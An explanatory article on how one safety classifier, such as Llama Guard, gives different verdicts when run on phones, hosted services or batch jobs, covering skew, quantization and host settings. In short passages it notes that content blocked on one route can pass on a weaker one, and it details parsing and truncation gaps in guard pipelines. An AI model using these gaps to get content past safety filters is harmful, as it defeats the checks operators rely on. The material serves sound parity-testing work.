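# Divergence between local and hosted deployments of the same safety classifier

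## How one safety classifier comes to run in several places

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels content or requests as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Online platforms run these models on posts and images, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Some are small networks trained on labelled examples. Others, called guard models, are built from language models. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, takes a message and a list of forbidden categories and generates a verdict. The same classifier often runs in several places at once, such as on a phone, behind a web service and in an overnight job over stored posts. Each running copy, with its own preprocessing, software, hardware and settings, is a deployment. Two deployments can return different decisions on the same input, even though their operators think of them as one model.

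### Reasons for keeping several copies

A safety classifier may run on a device because some messages should stay there or because the device may lose its connection. *Embedded content safety*, Microsoft's guide to the on-device version of its cloud moderation service, gives examples that include a PC that checks a language model's output and a car that may drive out of network range. For banks and government bodies, Microsoft instead suggests a container, a packaged copy of the software that runs in the customer's own data centre. *Announcing the public preview of Hybrid Azure AI Content Safety (AACS)* (Xing, 2024) gives control over sensitive data and shorter delays as reasons for both products.

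Cost has the same effect. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) report in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* that open guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take seconds per request without a graphics processor. They trained much smaller classifiers to reproduce the labels of Llama Guard 3, and one with 66 million parameters answered in about 24 milliseconds on a desktop processor. On some tasks, even a phone can match the speed of a hosted model. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a guard model for AI agents that operate phone apps. One version ran entirely on the handset, and the screen contents never left the phone. Its median delay was 4.70 seconds, against 5.11 seconds for a hosted Gemini model queried from the same device.

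Customers who use a hosted copy don't have to provide the hardware or maintain the system. OpenAI offers its moderation model free through an API, either as a separate call or attached to a request for generated text. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two guard models whose weights anyone may download. OpenAI does not serve these models through its own API, so users have to run them or find a host.

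Batch jobs are for work that can wait, such as re-scoring old posts after a policy change or evaluating a classifier before launch. The moderation model is also available through OpenAI's *Batch API*, which completes jobs within 24 hours. Its listed uses include running evaluations and classifying large datasets. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to label roughly 97,000 prompts in a batch job that took about 7.9 hours. They stored the model at 4 bits per number to fit it on a small graphics card, cut prompts at 512 tokens (word pieces), and processed 12 prompts at a time. A company serving the same model to live users might well choose a different precision, prompt limit and batch size.

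The copies vary in how much they have in common. Microsoft says its containers use the same core AI technology as the matching cloud services. It warns that the output of its on-device safety classifier models, which it has optimized for weaker hardware, "may vary from that of the Azure API", but does not say by how much.

### One message through the pipeline

The invented chat app message "I could kill my brother, he ate the whole cake" is harmless, but it contains a word that classifiers associate with violence.

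A product with several deployments of a classifier has to choose which one receives each request. In the hybrid product that Xing describes, cloud traffic can fall back to the on-device copy when the network becomes unstable. The same sentence may therefore reach one model when typed at home and another when typed in a railway tunnel.

The raw input may differ between deployments. The phone has the message as typed, while a batch job reads it from a database that may have dropped an emoji or cut a long text to fit a field. Applications may also send different parts of the same post. OpenAI's moderation model supports the harassment category only for text, so an application that sends an image without its caption gets a harassment score of 0 rather than a score based on the caption.

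Preprocessing is everything done to the raw input before the model runs, including decoding, resizing, cutting to length and splitting into tokens. For a guard model, it also includes applying the chat template, which is the fixed text and special tokens placed around a message. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer also supplies a written policy, so two teams using the same weights with differently worded policies effectively have two different classifiers. If a deployment cuts text off at 512 tokens, the limit da Cruz Filho and colleagues used, the model never processes a violation that begins after that point.

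Stored results can replace some of this work. The phone software in *MobileGrail* keeps the processed form of a screenshot for reuse in later checks. According to VentureBeat's *Pinterest details the AI that powers its content moderation*, Pinterest goes further by grouping posts with similar images under one signature and applying a single moderation decision to the whole group. A cache like that can preserve an old model's decision after a new model is deployed elsewhere.

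When the model computes a score, two deployments running versions with different weights are running different functions. Even identical weights do not guarantee identical scores, because the number format limits how precisely the network records each number it multiplies and adds. The 32-bit floating-point format, fp32, keeps about seven significant decimal digits. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps two or three, and between 0.5 and 1 its neighbouring values are 1/256, or about 0.004, apart. Quantization means storing or computing a model with fewer bits per number, for example as 8-bit integers (INT8), which allow 256 levels. The software keeps a scale for converting the integers back to approximate values. With a scale of 0.1, the value 0.34 becomes the integer 3 and comes back as 0.3.

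Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In bf16, adding 0.003 to 1 twice, with rounding after each step, gives 1, but adding the two small numbers together first gives about 1.008. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) explains that the order depends partly on the shape of the batch, the group of inputs that the serving software computes together. A message's score can therefore depend on how many other messages arrived with it. There is little evidence on how precision affects safety classifiers. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested one of their models in full precision and in 8 bits, and reported the two sets of results separately because they "differ slightly".

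The computation produces a score, usually read as the probability of a violation. In many guard models, the score is the probability that the next word is "unsafe". The threshold is the score at or above which the deployment flags an input, and the verdict is whether the input is flagged. The classifiers of da Cruz Filho and colleagues produce seven scores, one per category of harm, each with a default threshold of 0.5. They label a message unsafe if any score is over its threshold. Two deployments can therefore disagree on any of the seven categories.

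In the last step, the application acts on the classifier's output. It may block the message, send it to a human reviewer or only log it. OpenAI advises customers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. OpenAI's moderation step can also return an error instead of scores, in which case one application may let the message through and another may hold it back, even though the model is the same. Some systems run a second model at this step. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in sensitive domains and a slower reasoning model to review it, so if the first stage's verdict changes, the second stage may never run.

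Kasa and colleagues distinguish differences in this pipeline that change the input the model receives from those that change only the arithmetic performed on it. They tested classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion, not safety classifiers. In their experiments, differences in the input altered predictions even where the model was confident, while differences in arithmetic altered them only where the two leading classes were nearly tied.

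### Skew, drift and divergence

Engineers who run machine learning in production more often write about a related problem called training-serving skew, in which data or a model is handled differently in training than in use. Felipe Almeida, of the digital bank Nubank, gives the example of a model trained on a customer's purchases over the last 30 days, while a coding mistake makes the live system count only the last 15. A classifier trained on lower-case text would have the same problem if it were then given text with capitals.

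Drift occurs when a change in the world, such as new slang or a new kind of scam, makes the inputs differ from earlier ones even though the software is the same. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* defines skew by comparing current inputs with the training data, and drift by comparing them with past production data. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* uses "skew" more loosely, counting a change in the data between training and use as one cause, alongside mismatched pipelines (the next section covers Google's own cases) and feedback loops.

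Divergence is a disagreement between two deployments in current use, so it can be identified without reference to training. If both deployments receive the same stored message on the same day and return different verdicts, drift cannot be the reason, because the input is the same. Skew may be the cause if one deployment prepares text as in training and the other does not. Two deployments can also share a preprocessing mistake and agree on every verdict, so agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

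Two deployments have parity when they agree on the same inputs within a stated tolerance. Usually one deployment serves as the reference deployment, against which the others are compared. Recommendations differ on how wide the tolerance should be. Google holds that the same example should give exactly the same result in training and in use, and that a discrepancy probably means an engineering error. Almeida recommends tolerating differences of a few decimal places in a model's inputs, because they usually don't affect its output. For a safety classifier with a hard threshold, this tolerance is safe only for inputs whose scores are not close to the threshold.

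### Flips, and why totals hide them

In an invented example, the hosted copy gives the message about the cake a score of 0.52, and the copy on the phone gives it 0.49. Both use a threshold of 0.50, so the hosted copy flags the message and the phone copy lets it pass. A flip is an input on which two deployments return different decisions.

The scores differ by 0.03, and the same difference would not have changed the decision at 0.90 and 0.87. A shift in score can flip the decision only if it is at least as large as the margin, which is the distance from the score to the threshold. Here the margin is 0.02 on the hosted copy and 0.01 on the phone. Some authors instead measure margin as the gap between the two most probable classes. With two classes and a threshold of 0.50, that gap is twice the distance to the threshold, so scores of 0.52 and 0.48 give a margin of 0.04.

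The second invented case has 1,000 messages. Each deployment flags 100 of them, and a dashboard shows a flag rate of 10% for both. Underneath, the counts look like this:

| | Phone flags | Phone does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted copy flags** | 90 | 10 |
| **Hosted copy does not flag** | 10 | 890 |

The deployments disagree on 20 messages. The flip rate, flips divided by the number of inputs compared, is 2%, but the copies disagree on 18% of the 110 messages that at least one of them flagged. Comparing flag rates doesn't reveal these disagreements because the gap between the rates depends on the difference between the two off-diagonal counts, here 10 minus 10, while the flip rate depends on their sum. Two deployments that each flag 100 messages could have anywhere from 0 to 200 flips.

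Accuracy has the same weakness. On every flip exactly one deployment is right, and if each is right on 10 of the 20, their accuracy is identical. Kasa and colleagues make this complaint about the way companies monitor classifiers in general. It also limits what can be read into the finding in *MobileGrail* that quantization cost at most 1.4 points on one measure of quality, since cases gained can cancel cases lost. Finding flips takes paired results, input by input. Even the pairing can go wrong: OpenAI notes that batch results may come back in a different order from the requests, so a comparison by line number would invent flips that never happened. (The statistics come later, with the method for testing parity.)

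### What a flip costs

An evaluation measures only the deployment it was run on. A team that measures false alarms in a batch job and then launches a phone copy with a shorter text limit has not measured the phone copy's false alarms. The average result may be similar, but a few changed verdicts can matter a good deal if they fall on the rare, serious cases the classifier is meant to catch.

Divergence lets content blocked on one route pass on another. Someone whose post the website rejects can try the app, and anyone who notices the pattern can use the weaker route on purpose. A reviewer handling an appeal may run the post through a third copy and fail to reproduce the original decision.

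A threshold chosen for one copy may also be wrong for another. In another invented case, a team settles on 0.50 using a local copy, but the hosted copy's scores run 0.03 lower throughout. Messages that scored from 0.50 up to 0.53 locally now pass. Because the shift is uniform, lowering the hosted threshold to 0.47 restores the old verdicts. In the case of the 1,000 messages, no threshold on the phone would match the hosted copy's verdicts, because the phone would have to flag 10 messages that it scores below 0.50 and pass 10 that it scores at 0.50 or above. Scores can also change over time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

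## Google's production pipelines: inputs prepared differently in training and in use

Systematic research on training-serving skew largely began with papers that Google engineers published between 2017 and 2019. The papers concern models that rank apps or target advertising, not safety classifiers. These models take features, which are named values such as a user's country or the number of times an app has appeared on screen. A production pipeline can have thousands of them. Often one program computes the features from stored data for training, and another computes them for live requests. If the two programs disagree, the model usually still returns a score, so the fault produces no error message.

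### Faults in three Google products

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's software for checking training and serving data, and the faults that teams used it to find. One team, called Product B in the paper, used a model to improve the way apps collect customer feedback. The checks found three errors. The serving data had more features than the training data, and one training feature contained unexpected text in a large share of examples. Those two errors pointed to bugs in the code that generated the data. The damaging error was in another feature, which had values in the serving data that never occurred in training. The team found that separate code paths had produced lower-case text for serving and camel-case text (capitals inside a word, as in "PhotoEditor") for training.

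A model that looks up each string in a list treats "photoeditor" and "PhotoEditor" as unrelated values, so what it learns about one doesn't apply to the other. The team added a lower-casing step to training. Zinkevich and colleagues report that this measurably improved model quality but give no figure.

Product C builds lists of people who resemble an advertiser's existing audience. Its team was moving from one machine-learning platform to another when the checks showed that a significant fraction of the training data was missing features. The team found a bug in the pipeline that generated the data. It is unclear whether the move introduced the bug or only exposed an old one, and the account reports no gain from a repair.

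*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes the platform that Google built to train, check and serve models, and its use for recommendations in the Google Play app store. A first stage picks a short list from more than a million apps, and a model then ranks the list. The team compared statistics from the serving logs and the training data for the same day, so drift over time could explain little of any difference. A few features were always present in training and always missing from the logs. If the logs recorded what the live model received, the model had learned to rely on values that it never got in use.

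The team then ran an A/B test, which compares results between users given different versions, and found that removing the skew raised the app install rate on the store's main landing page by 2%. The paper's abstract attributes a 2% rise in installs more loosely to "improved data and model analysis", but the case study ties it to this repair and this page. Baylor and colleagues do not name the features or explain why they were missing. They also do not count how many rankings changed, so the 2% measures the fault's effect on installs and can't be read as a flip rate.

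TFX partly addresses this problem by exporting data transformations, such as the mapping from text values to numbers, as part of the trained model. A serving team then can't accidentally use a different version of the mapping. This method would have prevented Product B's mismatch if lower-casing had been one of the exported steps. It would not have helped Google Play, because a transformation cannot restore a missing value.

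### How the comparison works

The checks start from a schema, a written description of the values that each feature should have. Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues (2018), in *Data Infrastructure for Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a feature called "event", which must have exactly one value, either "CLICK" or "CONVERSION", in every example. The software drafts the schema from existing data and the team corrects it. When an example arrives with the value "IMPRESSIONS", the software raises an alert and proposes adding the value to the schema. The team then has to decide whether the new value is valid or comes from a bug in the code. By 2018 the system was checking more than a petabyte of data a day.

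A schema that catches impossible values can still miss wrong values that are plausible. If a user has made 12 purchases and the live system counts 7, both numbers pass the schema. To find such errors, engineers log the features that the live model received, attach an identifier to each request, and join the log to the training data on that identifier. They can then compare the two versions of each example feature by feature. TensorFlow's open-source tool *tfdv.DetectFeatureSkew* makes this comparison. Engineers name the identifying features, list any features to ignore, and can round decimals before the comparison. The tool can also return a sample of mismatched pairs, which engineers need in order to find the cause.

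Where no identifier links the two sets, engineers can only compare distributions. For features with distinct categories, Google's tools use the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference in the share of any single value. In this invented example, the feature is the language of a message:

| Value | Share in training | Share in serving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
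| Spanish | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| French | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Missing | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The distance is 0.18, and the value responsible is "missing". Breck and colleagues chose this measure because it points engineers to a particular value. They found an alert such as "the most frequent value changed" more useful than a high reading on an abstract measure like Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also rejected the chi-squared test, which raises many false alarms on large datasets where a little drift is normal. For numerical features, the current tools use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two.

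*The ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW function*, Google Cloud's documentation for a current product, gives a default alert threshold of 0.3. At that threshold, the language feature would pass, although 18% of live messages have lost their language label. The check is even less sensitive to errors in features with many values. If a feature has 50 values, each with a 2% share, and one code path changes the capitalization of all of them, every value is wrong but the L-infinity distance is only 0.02. A schema check would catch this error because none of the new strings is on its list. Neither check would detect a bug that swaps values between users, since the totals stay the same, so finding it requires paired records, as with flag rates.

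Lower thresholds also have a drawback. Baylor and colleagues saw teams switch off data checks that produced too many false alerts or alerts they couldn't understand. In their experience, loose thresholds on model quality caught most bugs, because most bugs had dramatic effects. They add that this impression is subject to strong selection bias, since they may never have noticed subtler faults. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also notes that measures of input change correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance.

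### Google's rules and tests

In *Rules of Machine Learning*, Google calls explicit monitoring the best solution to skew, because changes to a system or its data can otherwise introduce skew unnoticed. Several of the rules also help remove the second code path. Rule 29 recommends saving the features that the live model used and training on those saved values instead of computing them again. The YouTube home page switched to this method, which significantly improved quality and simplified the code. For teams that can't log everything, the rule recommends logging a small fraction to check whether training and serving agree. Rule 32 recommends sharing code between the two pipelines and using the same programming language for both.

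Identical code can still produce different features in training and serving if it reads a table that changes. Under Rule 31, a team that looks up a document's comment count in such a table should expect the count to differ between the two. Copying the table hourly or daily reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A safety classifier that uses an account's number of past reports as an input would have the same problem.

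Under Rule 37, the source of the exact-match standard mentioned earlier, a model normally loses some quality on held-out data and some more on the next day's data, but it should not lose any more on live traffic. Rule 24, on comparing a new model with the current one, recommends first comparing a model with itself. The difference should ideally be zero, and any difference shows how much disagreement the system produces when nothing has changed.

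*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) turned similar advice into 28 tests. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and a full point for automating it. One test requires a schema, and another checks live inputs against it. The skew test checks that training and serving compute the same feature values, counting the features that differ and the number of examples affected for each. The canary test gives a new model a small share of live traffic first, which can catch a serving system that is too old to load the model.

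Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams about the tests. They describe the skew test as perhaps the most important and the least implemented, even though skew had caused production problems for many teams. Teams skipped it partly because it was difficult to implement. Some also assumed that the larger service supplying their features would detect any problem in the data. Another team discovered that the thousand-line file creating its input features had no tests.

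Saving every live input has become harder since then. *USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, still frequently sees models improve in offline tests and then do worse with live users, and it names mismatched user histories as a primary cause. The histories that ByteDance's models read grew from 50 actions in 2023 to 100,000 in 2025, and saving a complete copy for each request became too expensive. The paper's system saves the recent actions with a version marker and rebuilds the rest from storage. Some actions reach storage minutes or hours late, so without the marker, a rebuild based on timestamps would include actions that the live model never received.

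### A second company's experience

Nubank uses real-time models for decisions such as lending. Almeida blames skew mainly on miscommunication between the data scientists who train the models and the engineers who put them into production, often in a different programming language. In one of his examples, an R package represents the size of an empty list as a missing value, while the Java code in production returns zero. In another, the data scientist takes a feature named "num_transfers_last_day" to cover the last 24 hours, while the engineer counts from midnight. The live value is then usually too low, especially in the early morning.

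Nubank's method resembles Google's paired comparison, with some practical additions. Almeida uses an outer join, which keeps records that appear on only one side. This exposes cases that the live model should never have scored, such as in-person purchases sent to a fraud model trained on online ones. To save money, a team can compare a sample if it selects records from both sides by the same fixed rule, such as a hash of the identifier. Otherwise the two samples would contain different records.

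Almeida also warns against relying on the match rate alone. In his sample charts, a feature matches in about 90% of cases on one day and 60% on another, but the average difference is much larger on the first day. The percentiles show that errors on the first day were confined to a few extreme cases, while those on the other day affected the whole range. For a safety classifier, the first pattern could be worse if the extreme cases are the serious violations.

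Almeida, like Google, puts monitoring first, regarding it as the only defence that scales when other teams own the services supplying the data and can change them without notice. In a separate post, Almeida recommends a feature store, a central platform that supplies features for both training and live use. Keeping the training and live feature definitions in one place reduces skew, but a feature store can slow teams that want to experiment and may add delay to each request. Almeida does not say how much any of these measures improved Nubank's models.

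Before launch, Nubank runs a new model in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic but nobody acts on the scores. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unusual ship movements, includes a synthetic drill in which a shadow comparison exposed a bug that a test on held-out data had missed. The bug was in the code that encodes the model's live inputs, which the held-out test never ran. The model got a perfect result on that test, but this means little because the drill derived the correct answers from the model's own scores. It then failed the shadow comparison, where its scores differed by 0.61 on average against a limit of 0.05.

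### From features to messages and images

A safety classifier that runs on both a phone and a server also has two code paths for the same input. Comparing them is easier than in Google's cases, because a team can send the same message to both copies instead of matching old logs. But there are fewer ways to fix a mismatch. Product B's team changed the training data, while a company that runs a guard model trained by someone else usually has to change its own preprocessing. Sharing code is also difficult when the phone app and the server use different programming languages.

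The checks on individual features are harder to apply to messages. A message is a single field of free text, and nearly every message is different, so there is no list of permitted values and no meaningful share for each value. Teams that worked only with images or audio told Breck and colleagues they felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them. Google Cloud's skew function does not support remote language models or imported models in TensorFlow Lite, a format common on phones. For the models it does support, it examines the data before any preprocessing built into the model, so it would miss a fault in that preprocessing.

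The closest equivalent is to compare the token numbers (for text) or pixel values (for images) that each copy produces just before the model runs. Token numbers are whole numbers, so a team can require an exact match and start looking for the cause at the first mismatch. If one copy lower-cases "KILL" and the other doesn't, the sequences will usually first differ at that word. A different chat template would also cause a mismatch. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a way to prevent such differences in a language model that ranks job candidates. Training and serving share one versioned configuration that turns each record into text, although the paper doesn't measure how much skew this avoids.

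On a phone, Rule 29 conflicts with one reason for having a local copy. If messages must stay on the device, the company can't collect them or their token numbers to compare with the server's. It has to run the comparison on messages it is allowed to hold, which may not resemble the ones its users write.

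## Llama Guard as a local copy, a phone model and a hosted service

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama Guard models, so the same model can run on a developer's computer, on a phone and on the servers of competing hosts. The third generation, Llama Guard 3, includes an 8-billion-parameter text model, a 1-billion-parameter text model for phones and servers, and an 11-billion-parameter model that also accepts images. Each takes its text as a single sequence of tokens. When a message is short, most of those tokens come from the template around it, which each host or wrapper (a software library that prepares the input and interprets the output) can assemble differently.

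### How the model reaches a verdict

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out the template for Llama Guard 3. The template starts with markers that open the prompt and the user's turn, followed by a task instruction and a numbered list of categories, such as S1 for violent crimes and S11 for self-harm. Next comes the conversation, with each message labelled "User" or "Agent". The last instruction is to assess only the final message from one of these two roles and to answer "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories on a second line. The template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model writes its answer. For the message about the brother and the cake, the correct answer is "safe".

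To choose that word, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and the software converts the logits into probabilities. If *u* is the logit of "unsafe" and *s* is the logit of "safe", a score that considers only those two tokens is:

$$p = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{u} + e^{s}}$$

With *u* = 1.2 and *s* = 1.6, the score is 0.40. Software that uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, will generate "safe", but a deployment that flags scores of 0.30 and above will flag the same message.

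Probability on other tokens can also make deployments disagree. Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.45, "safe" has 0.40 and the rest of the vocabulary shares 0.15. The generated text will be "unsafe", but a deployment that compares the raw 0.45 with a threshold of 0.50 will let the message pass. Dividing 0.45 by the two words' total of 0.85 gives 0.53, which is over the threshold.

Some hosts don't use greedy decoding by default. Cloudflare lists a default temperature of 0.6 for *llama-guard-3-8b*, which means the software picks each token at random, favouring the likelier ones. At that temperature, the model would label a message with a score of 0.40 "unsafe" about 34% of the time, and two identical requests would get different verdicts about 45% of the time. At a score of 0.10, about one request in 40 would get an "unsafe" verdict. A customer can avoid this by setting the temperature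 to 0.

### What a host or wrapper can change

Even on Meta's page, the wording varies. The template has the phrase "according to our safety policy", but the worked example omits "to". TensorBlock's page for a quantized copy, *meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-1B*, uses the shorter wording. The missing word changes the token sequence, so it could change the verdict on a message close to the threshold.

Differences in the category list matter more because the list defines the policy. Meta lets developers give only the category names or add a full description of each. Two sets of descriptions exist for Llama Guard 4, the 2025 successor. The Llama Guard 4 page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* includes fraud, burglary and hacking among its examples of non-violent crimes. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*, the documentation for a hosted copy, adds threats and intimidation to that category. It also defines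 sexual content only as "erotica", while Meta's page includes depictions of nude adults. NVIDIA does not state which text, if either, its service puts into the template.

Some deployments use fewer categories or different ones. Hugging Face, which hosts the downloadable weights, shows developers how to leave out categories they don't need. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), a study of how language models apply regulations, used Llama Guard 3 8B to judge scenarios against a single rule. The model's packaged template has 14 fixed categories and no field for another policy, so the study bypassed it and built the prompt by hand.

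A handmade prompt also has to contain the right special tokens, the reserved markers that separate turns. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) used one prompt for all the guard models it tested except Llama Guard 3 and 4, which needed their own start and end markers. Llama Guard 4 uses different markers for the roles and the end of a turn than Llama Guard 3 does, even though Meta calls it a "drop-in replacement" for the 8B and 11B versions of Llama Guard 3. If a developer replaces the weights and keeps the old handmade prompt, the new tokenizer will probably split the old markers into ordinary text.

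A wrapper can also change which messages the model receives. Meta's template accepts a conversation of many turns. According to the *Llama Guard* page of Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, the library accepts one user message and, optionally, one reply. If a user asks "How much of it would I need?", the earlier turns can show whether "it" is flour or poison, but any-guardrail's copy doesn't receive them unless the developer pastes them in. Meta also requires the prompt to leave out the chatbot's reply when the model judges a user's message, and to include both the message and the reply when it judges the reply.

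Truncation can do more damage to Llama Guard than to a simple classifier. Cutting a long prompt at the end removes the output instructions and the marker that opens the model's answer, and cutting it at the start removes the policy. If a broken wrapper sends empty messages, the fault may be hard to notice because the model could keep returning confident, normal-looking verdicts. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that many guard models, given only a space as input, were highly confident that it was "safe".

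The 11B model evaluates one image per prompt, while Llama Guard 4 accepts several. When Meta compared the two on prompts with several images, it therefore gave the 11B model only the last one. Llama Guard 4 divides each image into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image. A deployment that resizes images before this step gives the model different tiles.

Finally, the application has to interpret the answer. Any-guardrail fails a message if the generated text contains "unsafe" anywhere and passes it otherwise, so an empty or garbled answer counts as a pass. A program that reads only the first line, as Meta's format allows, would pass an answer that has "safe" on the first line and "unsafe" on a later one, while any-guardrail would fail it. Such answers are plausible, since *ThinkGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard 2 sometimes produced conflicting outputs with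 repeated or erroneous labels.

### Where the hosts' documentation differs or is silent

The documentation for any-guardrail and three hosts covers different settings. The third host, Groq, offered Llama Guard 4 until March 2026.

| | any-guardrail | Cloudflare | NVIDIA | Groq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Llama Guard 3, 1B and 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 | Llama Guard 4 |
| **Choice of token** | Not stated | Random, temperature 0.6 by default | Greedy in the example | Not stated |
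| **Output limit** | Not stated | 256 tokens by default | 10 tokens in the example | Not stated |
| **Score** | None | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| **Number format of the running copy** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

NVIDIA's page in effect describes two deployments. It lists vLLM, a program for serving language models, as the inference engine, but its sample code runs the model in bf16 with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models locally. The page does not compare the two.

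Groq's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* advises customers to configure "appropriate safety thresholds", but its example only prints the generated text. In *Add support for logprobs in model API response*, a user named Verdi asked Groq for token probabilities because the service did not return them for its models. Without them, a customer can't calculate a score or apply a threshold to it.

The role of a system message, which normally gives a chatbot its general instructions, is also unclear. The community guide *Llama Guard 4* says Groq's customers don't need one. Cloudflare's 2025 documentation allowed only user and assistant messages and offered an optional structured answer with a true-or-false "safe" field. In a later version of the page, most examples begin with the system message "You are a friendly assistant". Cloudflare does not explain whether the template drops that sentence or passes it to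 Llama Guard as part of the conversation.

A provider can also withdraw a hosted copy while local copies keep running. Groq retired Llama Guard 4 in favour of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, so a team that had tested its local copy against Groq's could no longer do so.

### The phone version of 2024

*LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta fitted a guard model into a phone's memory. The team started from Llama 3.2 1B, the same pre-trained model used for the ordinary Llama Guard 3-1B, which takes up 2.8 GB in bf16. They first removed 4 of the model's 16 layers and narrowed the others, reducing its size to 2.1 GB.

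They then stored the weights as 4-bit integers from −8 to 7. Each group of 256 weights shares a scale, equal to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7.5. If that weight is 0.15, the scale is 0.02, and a weight of 0.047 is rounded to 0.04. The team fine-tuned the model with this rounding applied so that the weights could adjust to it. The layers with 4-bit weights take 8-bit inputs, and most of the rest of the model uses bf16.

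Quantizing these layers cut the size to 0.9 GB, and rounding the values in the table that converts tokens into numbers cut it to 0.5 GB. Llama Guard's answers need only 20 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so the team's last step was to delete the output connections for the rest, which left a file of about 440 MB. The team fine-tuned the small model to imitate Llama Guard 3-8B, which raised its F1 by 1.3 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On a Motorola phone, the model produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens per second.

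Fedorov and colleagues compared the phone model with the bf16 model on Meta's internal test data. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful messages that the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the model flags.

| Language | F1, bf16 | F1, phone | False positives, bf16 | False positives, phone |
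|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

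Fedorov and colleagues write that the phone model's F1 is equal or better in five of the eight languages other than English, but their table shows this for only four. The false-positive rate rose in six of the eight and fell in none. In French, it was six times as high.

The paper does not report how many messages received different verdicts from the two models, but the rates imply a minimum. If both models judged the same German messages, their verdicts differed on at least 7.5 of every 100 harmless ones. The real number could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these rates. Some verdicts could differ even in Italian, where the rates are identical. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of 4-bit storage, because the phone model has fewer layers and was trained differently.

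### Quantized copies of later guard models

Newer competitors to Llama Guard 3 include Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard, NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. QuantFactory's *Qwen3Guard Gen 0.6B GGUF* is a third-party quantized copy of Qwen3Guard's 0.6-billion-parameter version. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model that picks one of 23 category codes, with "sec" for safe, so a program that looks for the word "unsafe" would pass everything the model flags. Meta still considers the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 useful on phones and similar devices, since Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters.

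Meta's card for Llama Guard 4, as NVIDIA reproduces it, has no results for a quantized copy. Red Hat AI made two such copies and, in 2026, tested them and the original on 39 public datasets in vLLM. One copy uses 8-bit weights and inputs, while the other uses 4-bit weights and keeps the inputs at 16 bits.

| | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average F1, 39 datasets** | 0.671 | 0.669 | 0.665 |
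| **Average recall, 39 datasets** | 0.571 | 0.568 | 0.563 |
| **Recall, DecodingTrust Stereotypes** | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.370 |
| **Recall, I-Physical-Safety** | 0.340 | 0.310 | 0.330 |
| **Recall, I-Controversial** | 0.425 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| **F1, Toxic Chat** | 0.433 | 0.436 | 0.433 |
| **Recall, Toxic Chat** | 0.519 | 0.525 | 0.508 |

The average scores barely change, but the scores on some individual datasets change a good deal. On the stereotypes dataset, the 4-bit copy missed at least 4.9 of every 100 harmful inputs that the original caught. On Toxic Chat, the 4-bit copy caught fewer harmful messages than the original but had the same F1, so it must also have raised fewer false alarms. Red Hat does not publish verdicts or flip rates for individual inputs.

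Copies can also diverge because of the serving software or a setup mistake. According to Red Hat's notes, the tests used vLLM 0.15.0 with bug fixes not yet in that release, so a host running the plain release may not reproduce the results. The script that makes the Red Hat AI 4-bit copy ends with an instruction to copy the tokenizer and preprocessing files by hand. A user who forgets, or copies another model's files, has the right weights with the wrong preprocessing.

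*SafeVision* (2025) compares two settings of its guard model for images. One setting leaves the weights unchanged but stores the key-value cache, the intermediate results a language model keeps while it processes a sequence, in 4 bits. The paper describes the loss of performance as slight. Most of the figures fell by less than 0.05, but one fell from 0.970 to 0.878 and another rose from 0.989 to 1.000.

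### Flip rates in related models

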